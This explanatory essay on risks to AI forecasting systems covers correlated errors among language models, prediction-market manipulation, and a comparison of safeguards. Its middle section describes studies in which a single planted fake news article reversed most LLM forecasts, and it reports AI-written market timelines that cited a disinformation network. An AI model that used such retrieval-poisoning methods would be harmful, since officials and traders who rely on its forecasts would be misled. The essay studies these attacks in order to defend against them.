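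*The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured errors in actual forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered 568 Metaculus questions without searching for news. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes". By the averaging formula used earlier for repeated runs, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper's estimate is 1.3).

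But the 0.77 correlation isn't entirely due to shared mistakes. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who knew every true probability would have identical errors, and therefore a correlation of 1. The models are also old by now.

The paper found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus community's forecasts didn't move towards the models' answers significantly more than the eventual outcomes would explain. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

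Forecasting models other than language models can also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined Covid forecasting models submitted to a US government hub. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, but the improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

### Planted news and pushed prices

Systems that search the news can also all be wrong at once because someone has published a false story. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested this by fabricating a news article for each of several hundred questions. When a simple forecasting system had to read the article, it reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had favored the opposite outcome, depending on the model. Genuine articles changed forecasts about a third as often.

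Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's, from their published descriptions. Both search thoroughly, so they found the planted article in about 90% of runs. They reversed 22% to 74% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it, depending on the system and subject. The archives contained only a few thousand passages, so one article would probably be harder to find on the open web. Average accuracy hardly changed because the false articles sometimes supported the right answer, so a good Brier score is not evidence that a system can resist planted news.

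Unreliable news has already reached an AI system on a prediction market. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) analysed the AI-written news timelines on 152 of Polymarket's largest markets and found that they cited a pro-Russian influence network more than a thousand times. One entry from May said that the US and Iran had reached a deal and credited the *Financial Times*, but its link led to a site in that network. The newspaper had reported only that the two sides were getting closer. The analysis doesn't show that anyone planted the story to influence bets, or that the story moved the price.

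Many forecasting systems also use market prices, and people have long tried to move those prices. *When Predictions Become News* quotes a 1999 email from a German party's Berlin headquarters asking members to buy the party's contracts, because many voters mistook the prices for poll results. In October 2012, a large order on the exchange Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price from below 41 cents to nearly 49, but it soon fell back.

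In August 2026, several news organisations reported polls that a 21-year-old had invented. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), the exchange Kalshi found no bets by him on the races the polls covered. Kalshi says its markets barely reacted. It also says that when another trader put more than $1 million on one candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, the odds moved for only nine seconds.

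Kalshi has an obvious interest in saying so, and smaller markets are easier to move. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and could still see the effects 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move.

The best-documented profits come from moving the price that settles a bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), as summarised by the crypto news site Unchained, studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Someone who had bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin elsewhere seconds before the deadline and raise its price just enough to win. About 821 traders took $8.2 million in periods with this pattern, and the price usually reverted within ten seconds. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an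 averaged price, which should make last-second buying much less effective.

The closest reported case of someone moving a prediction market to mislead machines is less certain. According to an account on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, a trader pushed up the price of a 15-minute contract, which led trading bots to sell the trader more of it. None of these cases shows anyone moving a market to deceive an AI forecaster.

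### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | When forecasts alter events | When institutions share mistakes | When someone plants news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts conditional on the response | works if the response is the only influence | no help | no help |
| Delayed publication | removes the influence | no help | removes much of the motive |
| Several systems | helps if their scores are relative | helps if their errors differ | helps if they read different sources |
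| Filtering the news | no help | little help | helps, but loses genuine news |

Delayed publication makes ordinary scores trustworthy again, because a sealed forecast can't affect the outcome. But a sealed epidemic warning doesn't protect anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues mention older proposals to have AI systems predict worlds they can't influence, which suggests a compromise. A ministry could seal a random tenth of its forecasts until the outcomes were known, and score the system only on those. The system would then do best by estimating what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, which is what officials need to know when deciding whether to intervene. This would suit routine questions, such as weekly demand for hospital beds, but not warnings of a deadly epidemic, which no responsible ministry would withhold at random.

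A less drastic option is to forecast only a short time ahead, though this gives less warning. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid forecasters chose periods too short for new health measures to make much difference.

Using several systems is the most broadly useful safeguard, but different brands may make the same mistakes, so a buyer should compare their errors on past questions. The buyer could also include human forecasters who work without AI.

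Zhang and Stadie tested a version of this against planted news. Separate runs read separate parts of the archive, and the system reported their median forecast. Combined with a filter for suspicious articles, this stopped the simplest attacks, but a more persistent attacker could still defeat it. The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the system's decisions when there was no attack. Splitting the archive requires control of it, so a system that searches the open web can use only the filter. For its most important questions, a ministry could keep its own archive and have someone check any single article that changes the forecast.
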